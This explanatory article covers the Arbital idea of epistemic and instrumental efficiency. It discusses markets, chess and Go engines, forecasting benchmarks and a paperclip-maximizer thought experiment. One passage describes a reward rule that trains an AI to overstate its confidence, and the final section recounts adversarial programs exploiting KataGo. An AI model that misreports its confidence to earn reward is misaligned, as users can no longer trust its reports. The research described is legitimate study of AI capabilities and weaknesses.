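# Epistemic and instrumental efficiency, the Arbital argument that people cannot outguess a superintelligence

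## What the Arbital page claims

Epistemic and instrumental efficiency are properties an agent can have relative to a less capable observer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American artificial intelligence researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defined them in the mid-2010s on Arbital, a website for explanations of technical ideas. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to you, within a domain, if it "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance". Epistemic efficiency concerns the agent's estimates, and instrumental efficiency concerns its choices. Yudkowsky had in mind machines far more intelligent than people. Such a machine could still be wrong, but nobody should expect to predict the direction of its errors, or to think of a better way to reach its goals than the one it picked.

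### The page and its history

Yudkowsky pitched Arbital in the summer of 2014 to a programmer who at first turned the idea down, then began building the site with him in January 2015. The programmer later told the story in *Arbital postmortem*. They wanted to make a better Wikipedia, with each page explaining a single concept and AI safety as the main subject. They opened a private version for MIRI at the end of 2015. In 2016 the team turned mostly to mathematics, hoping to reach a wider audience, but found hardly anyone willing to write the intuitive explanations that many people wanted to read. The project ended in 2017.

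Yudkowsky had by then written about a quarter of a million words on Arbital, mostly about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. By February 2025 the team behind the discussion forum LessWrong had worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public content to its own site, as it announced in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. An older copy is still available on GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to the forum. The LessWrong team listed the efficiency page seventh in its recommended reading, though in *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* it called the idea one of the "lesser known" ones.

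An index of Arbital pages credits Yudkowsky with the text, and he probably wrote the first version in 2015 or early 2016. The LessWrong team dates the site's main period of writing to roughly 2015 to 2017. A companion page, Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents*, contrasts a "2015-era" chess program with one from 1985, which suggests a date of 2015 or soon after. The term was in use by March 2016, when Yudkowsky, in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), listed instrumental efficiency among the concepts that a Go-playing program had just illustrated. The chess programs that the page calls "modern" are therefore about a decade old.

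### Terms behind the definitions

A superintelligence is a mind far better than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. Yudkowsky's usual example is a paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The example is convenient because paperclips are easy to count and the goal is unrelated to human welfare.

Utility is a number that records how much an agent prefers one outcome to another. For the paperclip maximizer it is simply the number of paperclips. Since actions rarely have certain results, the agent compares them by expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

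EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose one plan is certain to yield 1,000 paperclips, and another has a 20% chance of yielding 10,000 and an 80% chance of yielding none. The first has an expected utility of 1,000 and the second 2,000, so the paperclip maximizer chooses the second, even though it will probably end up with nothing.

Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence's estimates will be unbiased as far as people can tell. Bias, in the statistical sense, is the average error of an estimate. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy has a bias of two kilograms, and anyone who knows this can correct it by subtracting two. A scale that reads two kilograms too heavy half the time and two kilograms too light the other half is just as inaccurate, but its bias is zero, so there is no average error to subtract.

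The notion applies to choices as well as estimates. Arbital's companion page gives the example of an old chess program that moves its queen more often than winning requires. An opponent who notices this directional bias in the program's moves has found an inefficiency.

### The definitions and their qualifiers

Epistemic efficiency means that "you cannot predict directional biases in the agent's estimates" within the domain. If A is the agent's estimate of some quantity and T is the true value, your expectation of A − T, given everything you know, is zero.

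An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you in a domain if its strategy always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as any strategy you can think of. This is a much weaker condition than choosing the best possible strategy, because there may be a better one that neither of you has found.

The phrase "relative to you" limits these definitions, since the same agent can be efficient relative to a schoolchild but not relative to a specialist. Yudkowsky drops the qualifiers and calls an agent simply "efficient" only if it is efficient in both senses, relative to all of humanity and across all domains. He adds that such an agent would almost surely be superintelligent. It must always be able to learn a model of the world that predicts at least as well as that of any person or institution, including weather services and central banks. It must also be able to conceive of any useful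 strategy that humans can conceive of. On the companion page, Yudkowsky describes an observer "without machine assistance". This qualifier matters because a casual player with a strong chess program on a phone can find mistakes that the same player would never see alone.

A domain is the range of questions or tasks for which someone claims efficiency, such as chess or short-term share prices. A rival strategy must fall within that domain. Distracting the opponent might win more chess games than any opening, but that is not evidence that a chess program picked the wrong move.

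Yudkowsky doesn't separately define a "real" error, but he seems to contrast it with moves and estimates that merely look wrong to the observer, as when a beginner mistakes a deliberate sacrifice for a blunder. The qualifier is reasonable, but if someone explains away every apparent mistake as hidden cleverness, the claim of efficiency becomes impossible to refute. Testing the claim requires a way to identify errors that doesn't rely on the observer's impression, such as a stronger player who can check the move or a long enough record of results.

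The words "systematically" and "in advance" exclude luck and hindsight. If an estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, a person who calls it too high will be right half the time without any insight. A method that keeps working on new cases would count against efficiency. Errors that look obvious afterwards are not evidence against it, since market prices, Yudkowsky's main comparison for epistemic efficiency, sometimes undergo sharp corrections that hardly anybody could have timed.

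The phrase "under its own preferences" means that an agent can be instrumentally efficient whether or not its goals are good. If a paperclip maximizer melts down a hospital for the metal, it has made an instrumental error only if some other action would have produced more paperclips. A person can't show that the machine is inefficient by pointing to a plan that is kinder, or more profitable for its owners.

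Yudkowsky's definition of instrumental efficiency also leaves open whose probabilities to use. It refers to "utility or expected utility", and expected utility is needed because a plan's outcome can depend on luck. But calculating it requires probabilities, which could be yours or the agent's. If you think a mine is rich and the agent thinks it is empty, the two of you will rank the plan to dig there differently. If the agent is also epistemically efficient, you have no reason to trust your own estimate over the agent's, so you should use its probabilities to score the plans. If an agent planned well but had predictably bad beliefs, you could still improve on its plans. So although Yudkowsky defines the two kinds of efficiency separately, instrumental efficiency depends partly on epistemic efficiency.

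### Efficiency as a relation

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the idea in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The fullest version is in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a page of the book's online supplement, where they illustrate it with three chess players: an amateur, the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, and Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human.

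When Carlsen makes a move that looks bad to an amateur, the amateur should look at the board again and work out what Carlsen saw. Within chess, Carlsen is instrumentally efficient relative to the amateur. He is not efficient relative to Stockfish, because he may make losing moves against it that Stockfish can identify. His play is the same in both cases, so efficiency is a relation between two players rather than a level that one player reaches, like a rating. A claim that a player is efficient is therefore incomplete unless it says relative to whom.

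The example also shows why knowing that a mistake exists is of little use by itself. The amateur can be quite sure that Carlsen will make a mistake somewhere in a game against Stockfish, because Carlsen will probably lose. But without help, the amateur can't identify the mistake and name a better move.

Efficiency depends on the domain as much as on the opponent. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that people defer in this way to a few professionals, each in one profession, and that nobody has a reputation for never doing anything stupid in general. Efficiency across all domains would be new.

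### Claims that Yudkowsky does not make

An efficient agent does not know everything. On Arbital, Yudkowsky says he does not expect a superintelligence to know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in a star. He denies only that people could predict that it will overestimate the number by, say, 10%. The If Anyone Builds It supplement uses the same example with visiting aliens, thousands of years ahead of us in science, who estimate the hydrogen in the Sun. Their figure will be off, but it would be odd to predict that it will be about 10% too low because they will have forgotten how light hydrogen is.

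An agent can be somewhat better than you without being efficient relative to you. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a moderately stronger chess player will usually beat you but will still occasionally make a blunder that you correctly recognise. To be efficient, a player must be so much stronger that when one of its moves looks bad to you, the more likely explanation is a mistake in your analysis. A win rate therefore can't establish efficiency by itself, since a program could win nine games in ten and lose the tenth because of an obvious weakness.

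Short summaries tend to omit these limits. In *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the LessWrong team describes the page in one line, saying that "smarter than you" is vague and "Never ever makes a mistake that you could predict" is more specific. This description keeps the reference to "you" but leaves out the domain and the word "systematically".

Yudkowsky writes on the Arbital page that instrumentally efficient agents are unknown outside very limited domains. Perfect tic-tac-toe players exist, but he thought chess programs, though far stronger than any human, were "not yet so advanced" that every move resembling a mistake had to be secretly clever. He would not dismiss out of hand the suggestion that a person had found a better move. He does say that an ordinary player, someone who is not "an International Grandmaster with hours to think about the game", should treat a modern chess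 program as instrumentally efficient relative to them. Retellings overstate the page's claims most often when they discuss chess. A common version says the page presents Stockfish, which it never names, as an agent whose moves no human can improve on.

The stronger version comes from Yudkowsky himself. In his March 2016 essay on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, he wrote that everything he had said about instrumental efficiency held for machine chess "without amendment", and he laughed at the idea that even the smartest human could see a flaw in its play with the naked eye. This contradicts the Arbital page's caution about the best human players, though some of the difference may come from the conditions, since a glance with the naked eye differs from hours of analysis by a grandmaster. In the 2025 supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares return to a modest claim. They call Stockfish's moves efficient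 relative to their own chess abilities and leave open whether a world champion could ever fault one.

### The 2025 restatement

Yudkowsky and Soares now call the general idea "relative efficiency", which puts the most important qualifier into the name. They call Alice epistemically efficient relative to Bob, within a domain, if her probabilities may be imperfect but Bob can't predict any of the ways she is mistaken. They call her instrumentally efficient relative to Bob if she may pursue her goals imperfectly but he can't predict any of the ways she fails.

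This is close to the Arbital wording but not identical. A passenger may know that a taxi driver gets lost in the old town every time, yet have no idea of the right route. The driver is not efficient by the 2025 definition, because the passenger can predict a failure. But to show that the driver is inefficient by Arbital's definition of instrumental efficiency, the passenger would need to know a better route. Arbital's general definition, which rules out any real error that you can systematically predict, agrees with the 2025 definition. The difference is small for most purposes, but it means that a person may be able to show that a system is unreliable without being able to do its job any better.

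The word "efficient" comes from economics. Under the efficient market hypothesis, prices already reflect available information, so traders can't use that information to beat the market. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares complain that people hear "efficient" in its everyday senses and start the wrong argument, with one side insisting that markets are perfectly wise and just and the other refusing to submit to them. They think fewer people would have misunderstood if economists had said "inexploitable prices", because the formal hypothesis is only that certain markets are hard to exploit. They kept "efficient" because it is the standard term.

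## Predicting the errors of a better estimator

If you expect a superintelligence to overestimate the number of hydrogen atoms in a star by 10%, you must have some reason. Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that the superintelligence can use the same reason to correct its estimate before you hear it. This argument can be proved as a theorem under some strong assumptions, and it can fail when they don't hold.

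### The hydrogen example in numbers

Let X be the true number of atoms, a the agent's estimate, and I everything you know. The condition for epistemic efficiency, that you expect the agent's error to be zero on average, is then

E[X − a | I] = 0

To derive this, assume that the agent is Bayesian, meaning that it updates its probabilities on evidence exactly as probability theory requires. Assume also that it began with the same probabilities as you (the same "prior") and that it knows everything you know. Call its knowledge J. Its estimate is then a = E[X | J]. Because J includes I, the law of iterated expectations gives

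E[a | I] = E[ E[X | J] | I ] = E[X | I]

So the figure you expect from the agent is the same as your own current estimate, and the expected error is zero.

Suppose a standard method gives an estimate of 1.10 × 10⁵⁷ atoms in the star. You think there is a 60% chance that the method overstates the number by 10%, making the true number 1.00 × 10⁵⁷, and a 40% chance that it is right. In units of 10⁵⁷, your estimate is 0.6 × 1.00 + 0.4 × 1.10 = 1.04. An agent that knew only what you know would also answer 1.04, because it would already have allowed for the possible error.

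Suppose the agent now gets extra evidence about the method. With probability 60%, it raises the chance of an overstatement to 90%, and the agent answers 1.01. With probability 40%, it lowers the chance to 15%, and the agent answers 1.085. These answers average 0.6 × 1.01 + 0.4 × 1.085, which is 1.04 again. You know the agent will disagree with you, but you can't use that to improve your estimate until you hear its answer, which you should then adopt.

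The estimate of 1.04 is certain to be wrong, since the truth is either 1.00 or 1.10. It is 0.04 too high 60% of the time and 0.06 too low 40% of the time, so its average error is zero. You can therefore sometimes predict the likelier direction of an efficient agent's error, but you can't make the estimate better on average by moving it up or down. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about shares in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from *If Anyone Builds It*. The stock market rises on most days, but a low chance of a larger fall can balance a high chance of a small rise.

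### Where the derivation fails

The derivation fails if you have private information. If you toss a coin and look at the result, an agent that can't see the coin will give heads a 50% probability, and you will know exactly how far off that estimate is. Yudkowsky writes that any "thought process" people can use should also be available to a superintelligence. That covers reasoning but not observations, so the argument is weakest on questions about people's own secrets.

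It also fails if you can consider explanations that the agent can't. Yudkowsky acknowledges that you would make better predictions if the truth sometimes lay among your hypotheses but outside the agent's. An agent that believes all coins are fair will still give heads a 50% chance after seeing 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, and more tosses won't change its estimate. Different priors cause a milder version of the problem, because two Bayesians with the same evidence can each expect the other to be biased. Only a record of results can show which of them is right.

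Finally, an agent may not report what it believes. It might lie to serve its goals, but training can also make it misreport without any intent to deceive. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI whose reward is proportional to the probability it reported for the correct answer. If it is 80% sure of something and reports 80%, it earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (They give 0.64, apparently leaving out the second term.) If it reports 100%, it earns 0.8 on average. This reward therefore trains the AI to overstate its confidence, and anyone who knows the reward rule can predict the error. Rewarding the logarithm of the probability removes this incentive.

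The mathematics also assumes an ideal Bayesian, which has already drawn every conclusion that its evidence supports. No physical computer can do this, so the argument applies to a real superintelligence only if that machine has already thought of your correction or of something better.

A commenter on the Arbital page offers a short proof that humans cannot predict the errors in a superintelligence's predictions. The proof assumes that an AI will never knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about, and that superintelligences are by definition better than humans at predicting the errors left in their own predictions. If humans could predict such an error, the superintelligence could too. It would then know about a bias, which contradicts the first assumption. The commenter concludes that a superintelligence "cannot be efficient at any task", but "efficient" seems to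 be a slip for "inefficient", since the contradiction rules out the predictable error.

Even with the slip corrected, the proof assumes most of its conclusion. It requires the superintelligence to catch every error that any human would catch, which is very close to the definition of epistemic efficiency. Being better at finding errors overall does not guarantee this, since a proofreader who finds 95 of 100 misprints may miss one that a proofreader who finds only 60 catches. The proof still narrows the question of efficiency to how well a machine finds faults in its own estimates, which researchers can measure.

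### The market as a model

Yudkowsky's main evidence that such an estimator can exist comes from financial markets. The economist Eugene Fama, in *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), distinguished versions of the efficient market hypothesis by the information that prices must "fully reflect": past prices alone, all public information, or private information as well. Michael Jensen, in *Some Anomalous Evidence Regarding Market Efficiency* (1978), instead defined a market as efficient with respect to some information if nobody can profit by trading on it, after allowing for costs and risk.

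Jensen's definition allows small predictable errors. If a share is 0.2% too cheap and buying it costs 0.5%, you can know that the price is wrong and still be unable to profit. Yudkowsky's own example also allows small predictable errors, because in it he denies only that anyone can reliably predict 10% changes over one month in the share prices of the large American companies in the S&P 500.

A trader who seems to beat the market may only be taking risks that have not yet gone wrong. Fama therefore stressed that a test of market efficiency needs a theory of how much investors should earn for taking risks. Yudkowsky gives the example of a trader who profits steadily from selling options until one bad month wipes out all the gains.

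The If Anyone Builds It supplement explains how a market removes its errors. Suppose nobody in finance has heard of Super Mario, and Nintendo shares sell for a dollar. A hedge fund that learns about the game will rush to buy the shares, and its buying will raise the price. The fund profits by correcting the error, which leaves less for the next trader to exploit.

A single AI has no traders to correct its estimates. The nearest equivalent is training, which penalises wrong predictions and so tends to remove predictable errors. Yudkowsky and Soares note that more data and computing power may fix a particular prediction mistake automatically. But training can only penalise mistakes that show up during training. Anybody with money can also help correct a market price by trading on an insight, whereas a person who notices a bias in an AI's estimates has no such way to correct it. The market analogy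 therefore shows that a system can be very hard to outguess, but it doesn't identify a mechanism that would make a single AI so.

Even markets can't be completely efficient. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that if prices already reflected all information, nobody could profit from gathering it. Traders would stop paying for research, and prices would no longer reflect the information. Some mispricing has to remain to pay for the research that keeps prices roughly right. An AI doesn't need trading profits to fund its thinking, but thinking takes time and computing power, so it may sensibly leave an estimate rough. Someone who has already done the extra work could then predict the error.

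Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there are exceptions. In a footnote they mention friends who made good money by predicting how the Covid lockdowns would affect the stock market before others did. They also cite Warren Buffett, who made 12 billion dollars in six years from an investment in Bank of America, though they add that he was right about one company among a huge number. The Covid trades are the more awkward exception, because news of the virus was public and the friends presumably reasoned about it better. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that you can't beat the market "in most stocks most of the time". That is good reason to doubt anyone who claims to have spotted an error, but it doesn't mean that nobody ever can.

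### Bias, accuracy and inconsistent chess engines

An efficient estimate isn't necessarily a good one. A child and a superintelligence will both give a 50% chance of heads before a fair coin toss, so each is efficient relative to the other. A forecaster with a small constant error can be more accurate than one with large random errors, but it is still inefficient because you can predict its error and correct it. Similarly, an agent that overestimates in politics and underestimates in sport by the same amount has an overall bias of zero, but anyone who knows the pattern can correct both errors.

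People can look for errors in a chess engine's estimates even when no human could check those estimates directly. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. Leela scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They gave it pairs of positions that must have the same value, such as the positions before and after the only legal move.

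Leela was consistent most of the time. In 400,000 positions from a database of games, swapping White's and Black's situations changed its score by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of cases. Rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game when there are no pawns and no castling. But in 200,000 artificial positions of this kind, rotation or reflection changed Leela's score by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

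When two such scores disagree, even a novice can tell that at least one is wrong. Fluri and colleagues point out that nobody can tell in advance which one. This seems to make the error detectable but not directional. With both scores in hand, however, you can usually predict a direction. Suppose Leela gives a board 0.6 and its rotation −0.1. If you have no reason to trust one score more than the other, your best estimate is halfway between them, at 0.25. You should then expect the 0.6 to be too high and the −0.1 to be too low. For any two estimates a₁ and a₂, whatever the true value X,

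½[(a₁ − X)² + (a₂ − X)²] − [½(a₁ + a₂) − X]² = ¼(a₁ − a₂)²

The left side is how much you reduce the squared error by using the midpoint instead of picking one of the two scores at random. Here the reduction is 0.7² / 4, or about 0.12.

Leela's evaluations are therefore not efficient relative to a novice who can have it score the same board twice. A novice who sees only the 0.6, without an engine to consult, still cannot tell whether it is too high or too low, so Yudkowsky's qualifier about an observer "without machine assistance" matters for estimates as well as for moves.

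### Human and AI forecasters

On many forecasting questions, AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). A year earlier they had led by 20 points. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own benchmark, which compares AI models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. However, the human forecasts in that comparison dated from 2024.

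A tie of this kind does not show that the bots are efficient. Metaculus warned about the equally close spring results that failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. But even an exact tie would count against efficiency. If two forecasters have the same average squared error and sometimes disagree, the formula above implies that the average of their forecasts has a lower error than either. The same is true of the logarithmic scores that Metaculus uses. A professional who exactly matched the bots' score could therefore improve on the bots' forecasts by moving them partway towards the professional's own.

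Even a worse forecaster can sometimes correct a better one. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, worked out when this happens. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Let e be the better forecaster's error (forecast minus outcome) and d the other forecaster's disagreement with it. The best correction is to move the forecast by λd, where

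λ = −E[de] / E[d²], which reduces the Brier score by E[de]² / E[d²]

If E[d²] is 0.04 and E[de] is −0.01, the best correction is to move a quarter of the way towards the weaker forecaster, which improves the score by 0.0025. The formula provides a practical test of efficiency, because if the better forecaster is efficient relative to someone who knows both forecasts, E[de] is zero and no such correction helps.

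Tiwari and colleagues applied this test to markets, forecasting crowds and statistical models, with language models as the weaker forecasters. On 4,974 questions, the best of four language models had a Brier score 25% worse than these existing forecasts. Combining the language models' forecasts with the existing ones still improved on the existing forecasts' score by 3.35%. The language models made smaller corrections where more people had taken part, as one would expect if busier markets leave fewer errors to find.

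There is plenty of evidence that human forecasts improve those of weaker AI systems. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 30 runs in which ForecastBench gave its baseline models the same questions with and without a market price. The price improved 29 of the 30 and raised the median score from 51.5 to 68.1, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. The models would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price. They lacked the search tools of the strongest systems. Dominus tested 527 forecasters, human and AI, and found none that demonstrably beat the price it had seen, after correcting for the number of tests.

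The advantage of adding human forecasts to a model's may be disappearing in some areas. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament on predicting the success of new ventures, in which combining the best human's forecasts with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better than using the model alone. That result is consistent with the model being efficient relative to people, but it covers one narrow task and a simple way of combining forecasts. Combining the forecasts of the 2026 professionals with those of the bots that now match them would be a better test.

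Another way to test efficiency is to look for a consistent bias, and researchers have found several. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models overestimated the probability of "Yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. *OptimismBench* (2026) found a significant bias in all 16 models tested, optimistic in 14 and pessimistic in two. The bias vanished when the question stated the relevant base rate, because the models repeated that rate.

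But the direction of the bias depends on the subject. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), every model was too pessimistic about whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. Average forecasts ranged from 66% to 71%, while 75% of the trials finished. Someone who knew only that language models tend to be optimistic would have corrected these forecasts in the wrong direction. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in football forecasts, though it averaged them across seven model versions, which could hide biases in individual models. To show that a model is inefficient, a critic has to learn its bias from old questions and then use it to improve forecasts on new ones.

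In some technical subjects, an expert who disagrees with the best AI should already suspect their own answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a specialist up to a day. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, answered 49 correctly. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had set those problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. Every corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer.

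People would have this experience with an estimator that was efficient relative to them, since the apparent errors turned out to be their own. The evidence is limited, because disagreement prompts a second look, so a mistake that Astra shared with an expert could have gone unnoticed. Astra also made errors that a specialist could recognise. Without internet access it failed three more problems, wrongly dismissing two of them as impossible. The one problem it never solved was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. The person who set it had started from the equation and so had the kind of private information that the derivation rules out.

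## Finding a better plan than a stronger planner

Suppose someone tells you that a paperclip maximizer will make a million paperclips by buying steel wire and bending it (plan X). You think it could make two million by opening its own mine (plan Y). On Arbital, Yudkowsky says you should strongly expect the machine not to choose X. If it does, you should conclude that Y has a flaw you missed or that X will produce more paperclips than you thought, not that the machine failed to think of the mine.

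You can't be confident that the machine will choose Y either, because there may be a plan better than both. Yudkowsky recommends usually just saying that the machine wouldn't do X because Y would produce more paperclips. Going through the exceptions every time would give X too much attention, when we only considered it because somebody mentioned it.

The argument assumes that the machine can think of Y, as efficiency requires, that Y is available to it, and that you have its goal right. If you have the goal wrong, the machine may have chosen X because it is pursuing something other than paperclips.

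### A worked example

Yudkowsky gives no numbers, but some invented ones show how much depends on the strength of the planner. Say you are 95% sure that Y is better than X. If Y is better, a strong planner overlooks this and picks X one time in 1,000. If Y isn't better, the planner picks X half the time and some third plan otherwise. Before it acts, the chance that it will pick X is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 2.6%, so you can safely predict that it won't. If it does pick X, Bayes' theorem gives

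P(Y is better | it picked X) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.04

Your confidence in Y should fall from 95% to about 4%.

If a weaker planner overlooks Y one time in five, the same calculation gives 0.19 / 0.215, or about 88%, so it is reasonable to keep believing in Y and conclude that the planner probably made a mistake. An oversight rate of about one in 38 would give even odds. A commenter on the Arbital page considered Google Maps as a possible efficient agent but rejected it, guessing that a route that looks stupid has about a 40% chance of being stupid.

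How sure you were beforehand matters too. If you were 99.99% sure of Y, seeing the strong planner pick X would still leave you 95% sure. Even a very strong player can miss a checkmate in one move, and you might be right that it has. Only a planner that never misses a better plan of yours, as efficiency strictly requires, should make you give up Y no matter how sure you were.

The oversight rate also has to apply to the kind of plan you have in mind. A planner that misses one plan in 1,000 on average could still miss nearly every plan of one rare type.

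### Predicting a move and improving on it

This argument is easy to confuse with Vinge's principle, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the rejection letter from the editor John Campbell, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

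Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. Its programmers therefore had to give up the ability to predict its exact moves to build a program that played better than they did.

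The principle concerns what you can predict with your own thinking in the time available. A reader objected that anybody could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its calculations on paper, which is true but would take an absurd amount of time. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who later wrote about the unpredictability of AI, cites Stephen Wolfram's related idea that you can't predict the complex behaviour of some programs without running them.

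Efficiency is about whether you can improve on a move, not whether you can predict it. Once you learn perfect tic-tac-toe, you can predict a perfect player's moves, except for choices between equally good ones, but you will never find a better move. If someone picks chess moves by rolling dice, you can't predict the moves, but you can easily find better ones.

Vingean uncertainty is being unsure what a smarter agent will do while being confident that it will get what it wants. You may have no idea where Deep Blue will move next and still be nearly certain that it will beat you. This limits what you can conclude from the argument about X and Y. Yudkowsky warned in his 2016 essay on AlphaGo that you should be no more confident of a paperclip maximizer's exact plan than of AlphaGo's next move. You should expect the maximizer to get at least as many paperclips as your best plan would produce,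 probably by a route you haven't thought of.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. On each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. You therefore make the same forecast of the next move for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

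Suppose your opponent makes a move to which you gave a 1% chance. If the opponent is Deep Blue, this is bad news. Deep Blue rated the move above every alternative, including the one you expected, so it is probably better than you realised. If the opponent is RandomBlue, the same move is good news, because the random draw probably picked a move that you were right to think was poor.

In the worked example, RandomBlue is just as likely to pick X whether or not Y is better, because its probabilities come from you. You therefore learn nothing about whether Y is better from seeing it pick X, and you remain 95% sure that Y was better. You can learn from a strong planner's choice because the planner has worked out things about the position that you haven't. If you could calculate every consequence yourself, you would learn nothing new about the position from Deep Blue's choice either.

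The comparison goes back to *Expected Creative Surprises*, which Yudkowsky posted on 24 October 2008. In that version the strong player was Kasparov, and the imitation drew its moves from Yudkowsky's guesses about what Kasparov would do. Yudkowsky played only about two games a year, but he expected to beat the imitation easily because he would always play the best move he could see, and the imitation would play it only some of the time.

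### The time machine

Arbital's companion page also pictures an efficient agent as a time machine connected to an output channel, rather than as a mind with intentions or character. For every possible output, the machine checks how many paperclips the future would contain, and it then produces the output that leads to the most.

The time machine metaphor is meant to stop people from thinking they could persuade the machine. Arbital suggests that if you picture a paperclip maximizer as a mind, you may imagine convincing it that humans are productive and that it would do better to trade with them than to turn them into paperclips. You can't argue with a time machine, so the question becomes which future contains more paperclips. The metaphor leaves open whether trade is the better plan, but it keeps you from deciding based on what you hope is true.

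Yudkowsky says the time machine metaphor misleads people about capabilities. A time machine could produce a 4,096-bit encryption key at once, because it would see which key worked. A real superintelligence has to compute its answers and might never find the key. In his AlphaGo essay, he accepted that a real paperclip maximizer would end up with fewer paperclips than the time machine. He claimed only that you could never forecast a systematic difference between them. Anyone who could would have found an inefficiency that everybody could know about.

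The time machine metaphor is safe only if the agent is efficient. If it has a weakness you could learn about, the metaphor will lead you to predict that the agent avoids mistakes it actually makes.

### Why markets don't help

Yudkowsky finds nothing in financial markets that corresponds to instrumental efficiency. A price is an estimate of what something is worth, not a choice between courses of action.

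He imagines spending a hundred million dollars to create a busy market that designs a nuclear power plant with a liquid fluoride thorium reactor. If the market were instrumentally efficient, anyone who proposed a design before trading began could be sure that either the market's final design would be at least as good or their own design was worse than they believed. Nobody knows how to set up such a market.

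Arbital mentions markets that could help a company choose between known courses of action by pricing its shares on the assumption that it takes each one. Even accurate prices would only rank the options somebody had proposed, and an efficient agent also has to think of the options. Evidence that this is possible has to come from machines that choose their own actions, and the clearest examples so far are machines that play games.

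### The Go program that lost to weak players

In March 2016, Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was such a case. After its second win against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, he mocked the professionals who thought they had seen it make mistakes. When Lee won the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note saying that AlphaGo's loss had at least partly invalidated what he had written. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs". He proposed the name "Kasparov Window" for the stage at which a machine is partly superhuman but a human can still learn its flaws and sometimes win. He said this window might be wider than he had thought, but he expected truly superhuman Go programs within a few years.

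KataGo seemed to be one. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). Their main adversary trained against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak versions and moving up to stronger ones. It had access to the neural network's evaluation of any position, but not to the network's internal settings. The adversary's training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

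Go programs search ahead before they move, and researchers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions examined. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at this setting. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which would take a good home computer more than an hour for each move.

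The adversary was nevertheless a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a novice and one of the researchers, beat it in both of his games, by 65.5 and 36.5 points. The adversary beat KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. These estimates were predictably too high, so KataGo failed the test for epistemic efficiency as well as the one for instrumental efficiency.

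People then learned to do the same. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it without help from a computer. According to *Human games*, the project's page of game records, Pelrine beat the top KataGo bot on a popular Go server in 14 games out of 15. In the other game the attack worked, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also beat the bot after giving it a nine-stone head start, the Go equivalent of an odds game in chess. A top human player with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

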